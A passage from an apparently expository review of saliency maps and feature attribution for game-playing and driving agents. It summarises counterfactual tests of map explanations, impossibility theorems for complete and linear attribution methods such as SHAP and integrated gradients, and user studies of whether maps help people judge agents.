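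Some claims could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. For a driving agent, the claim might be that brake lights are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise braking cars, which makes the agent slow down. An engineer can test this in a simulator by making the car ahead slow down with its brake lights off.

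In their own tests, they changed the state of the game and had the program draw the new frame, so the result was always a valid game image, unlike a frame with a blurred patch. The change must also leave the concept under test intact. For example, if the car ahead is repainted, a car is still there. Moving it into another lane also clears the road, so a change in speed could be due to either the car's new position or the clear road.

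In the first case, from Breakout, the map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks. The popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

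The other two cases came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. They followed the game for 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. All four changes reduced the reward, by different amounts, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The change in brightness correlated only weakly with the change in reward, with correlations of 0.041 to 0.274.

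In the last case, enemies seemed to become brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player, but there was no consistent relationship across 1,000 frames. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations between distance and brightness were close to zero, ranging from −0.063 to 0.039.

These results count more against the explanations than against the maps. An agent may treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, and a faithful map should then change. The Amidar map correctly highlighted the score, since altering the score made the agent play worse. But the brightness of the highlight didn't show how the agent used the score or how much a change would hurt its play. Distance was also a crude measure of danger, because a nearby enemy may be moving away. Huber and colleagues also object that when a claim fails, the test doesn't show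 whether the map was faulty or the person misread it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are tools for exploration, and that explanations need other evidence. Exploring with a map can still save a lot of searching. Greydanus and colleagues saw from saliency maps that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so they inspected the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught. Retraining it with a penalty would have tested whether this was why it wasn't tracking the ghosts.

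### What an attribution score cannot reveal

Some limits apply however well a method performs in these tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove one for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over a set of reference inputs $X$:

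$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A saliency method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The problem already appears with a single feature. Suppose two agents brake according to the gap to the car ahead, which is now 30 metres, and the reference is a gap of 100 metres:

| Braking score at a gap of | 100 m | 32 m | 30 m | 28 m |
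|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the gap's score to be 0.6 for both agents, even though A would brake harder and B would ease off if the car came 2 metres closer. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing a feature increases the output. The score can also be 0 when the output depends on the feature. If a third agent had a braking score of 0 at both 100 and 30 metres, the gap's score would be 0 even if the agent braked hard at 28 metres.

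The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a person must decide from a feature's score whether the model shows behaviour A or behaviour B near the current input. Let "specificity" be the chance of correctly recognising A and "sensitivity" the chance of correctly recognising B, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof requires reference inputs outside the range of changes in question and a model class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, which neural networks satisfy. It applies to single features and to groups of features, such as all the pixels of a pedestrian.

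This is a worst-case result. A particular agent may behave regularly enough for its scores to be informative, but you can't tell from the scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For a simple family of one-feature models, the score had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler methods, including plain gradients, all did about as well as guessing. But those tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and one pixel has little effect on the network's output for most images, so they don't show how well the methods would do for a whole pedestrian.

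Despite the theorem, a plain gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, and integrated gradients still account for the total difference in the model's output between the image and the reference. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or attention maps because they are not both complete and linear, but this is no evidence that they work. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually also fails on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scoring them in groups can succeed.

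The most reliable option is to make the change and run the model again. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that $n$ runs with random values of the feature detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ or more with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $\delta$ is the range of changes and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If $L\delta = 1$ and an effect of 0.05 matters, 22 runs give a 90% chance of finding it, with no false alarms. The cost rises steeply when features can interact. The researchers' example with ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 runs. An engineer who asks about one pedestrian has a much easier task than one who asks about every combination of pixels.

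### What people learn from maps

Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps on agents with a planted flaw. They added "hint" pixels to the top of each game frame, using brightness patterns to indicate the move a strong agent would make. One set of agents trained with these hints, while a control set trained with random patterns in the same place. After three million frames, both sets matched or exceeded human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly differed between the two sets and showed that the agents trained with hints were responding to them.

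This test is valuable because the researchers knew in advance what the maps should show. But it was also easy, because the hints were small, separate from everything else and always correct. In traffic, a misleading cue often lies on the same object as the proper one. The researchers don't report scrambling the hints during play, which would have confirmed how much the first set depended on them.

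They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. Eleven correctly chose the control agent after watching ordinary videos, and 18 did after watching the same videos with saliency maps. The maps probably helped, but everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing. Even with the maps, eight students chose the flawed agent and five couldn't tell.

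*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger experiment that randomly assigned 133 people to four groups. Everyone watched short videos of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Two groups saw important moments, where the agent's best action was clearly better than its second-best, and the other two saw randomly chosen moments. Within each pair, one group also saw saliency maps made with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

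The participants had to choose the better of two agents in three comparisons. They also picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones:

| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Correct comparisons | Average score for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 70% | 2.50 |
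| Important | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of moments mattered more than the maps. The researchers measured effects with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if two groups do equally well and 1 if everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. Showing important moments improved the object scores, and the effect was statistically significant both without maps (0.34) and with them (0.58). It also improved the comparisons in the groups without maps (0.30), but the effect with maps was not significant (0.13).

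None of the improvements from adding maps were statistically significant. The closest to significance was the rise from 54% to 65%, an effect of 0.21 (p = 0.062). Among people who saw important moments, maps also seemed to improve written descriptions of the agents' strategies, with an effect of about 0.20 (p = 0.088). For random moments, the object score fell by half when maps were added, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so it is unclear whether the maps did harm.

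Many participants may not have used the maps. Fewer than a third of their explanations in the object task mentioned the highlighting, and some people complained that it was hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good when its map was spread across the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned what was important. SARFA's maps did help people solve chess puzzles, perhaps in part because a chess position doesn't move. A passenger glancing at a dashboard would have even less time to study a map than someone who can pause a video.

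Results are more favourable when people are asked whether they like an explanation. Zuo and colleagues showed people VisionMask's maps, and most found them helpful, but the study had no group without maps and didn't test anyone's predictions. *UniDrive* (2026) asked 25 licensed drivers to choose between explanations from its own driving model and from a general video model. They preferred *UniDrive*'s more than 74% of the time on every criterion, and 82% of the time on trustworthiness. These figures measure plausibility, because drivers can't tell from a convincing description whether it matches the cause of the car's action.

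A stricter test is to put deliberate mistakes in the explanations. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a simulated driving study with 232 people that varied the errors in a car's explanations, and the difficulty and apparent danger of the drive, to see how these affected people's comfort with the car, reliance on it and confidence in it. However, the explanations were not heatmaps.

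*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) is more relevant to saliency maps. In its simulator, an agent suggests a direction at each junction and explains it with text, a decision tree or a map of important features. The agent is sometimes wrong, but participants also have a small street map that is always correct, so researchers can count how often people follow a bad suggestion with each kind of explanation.
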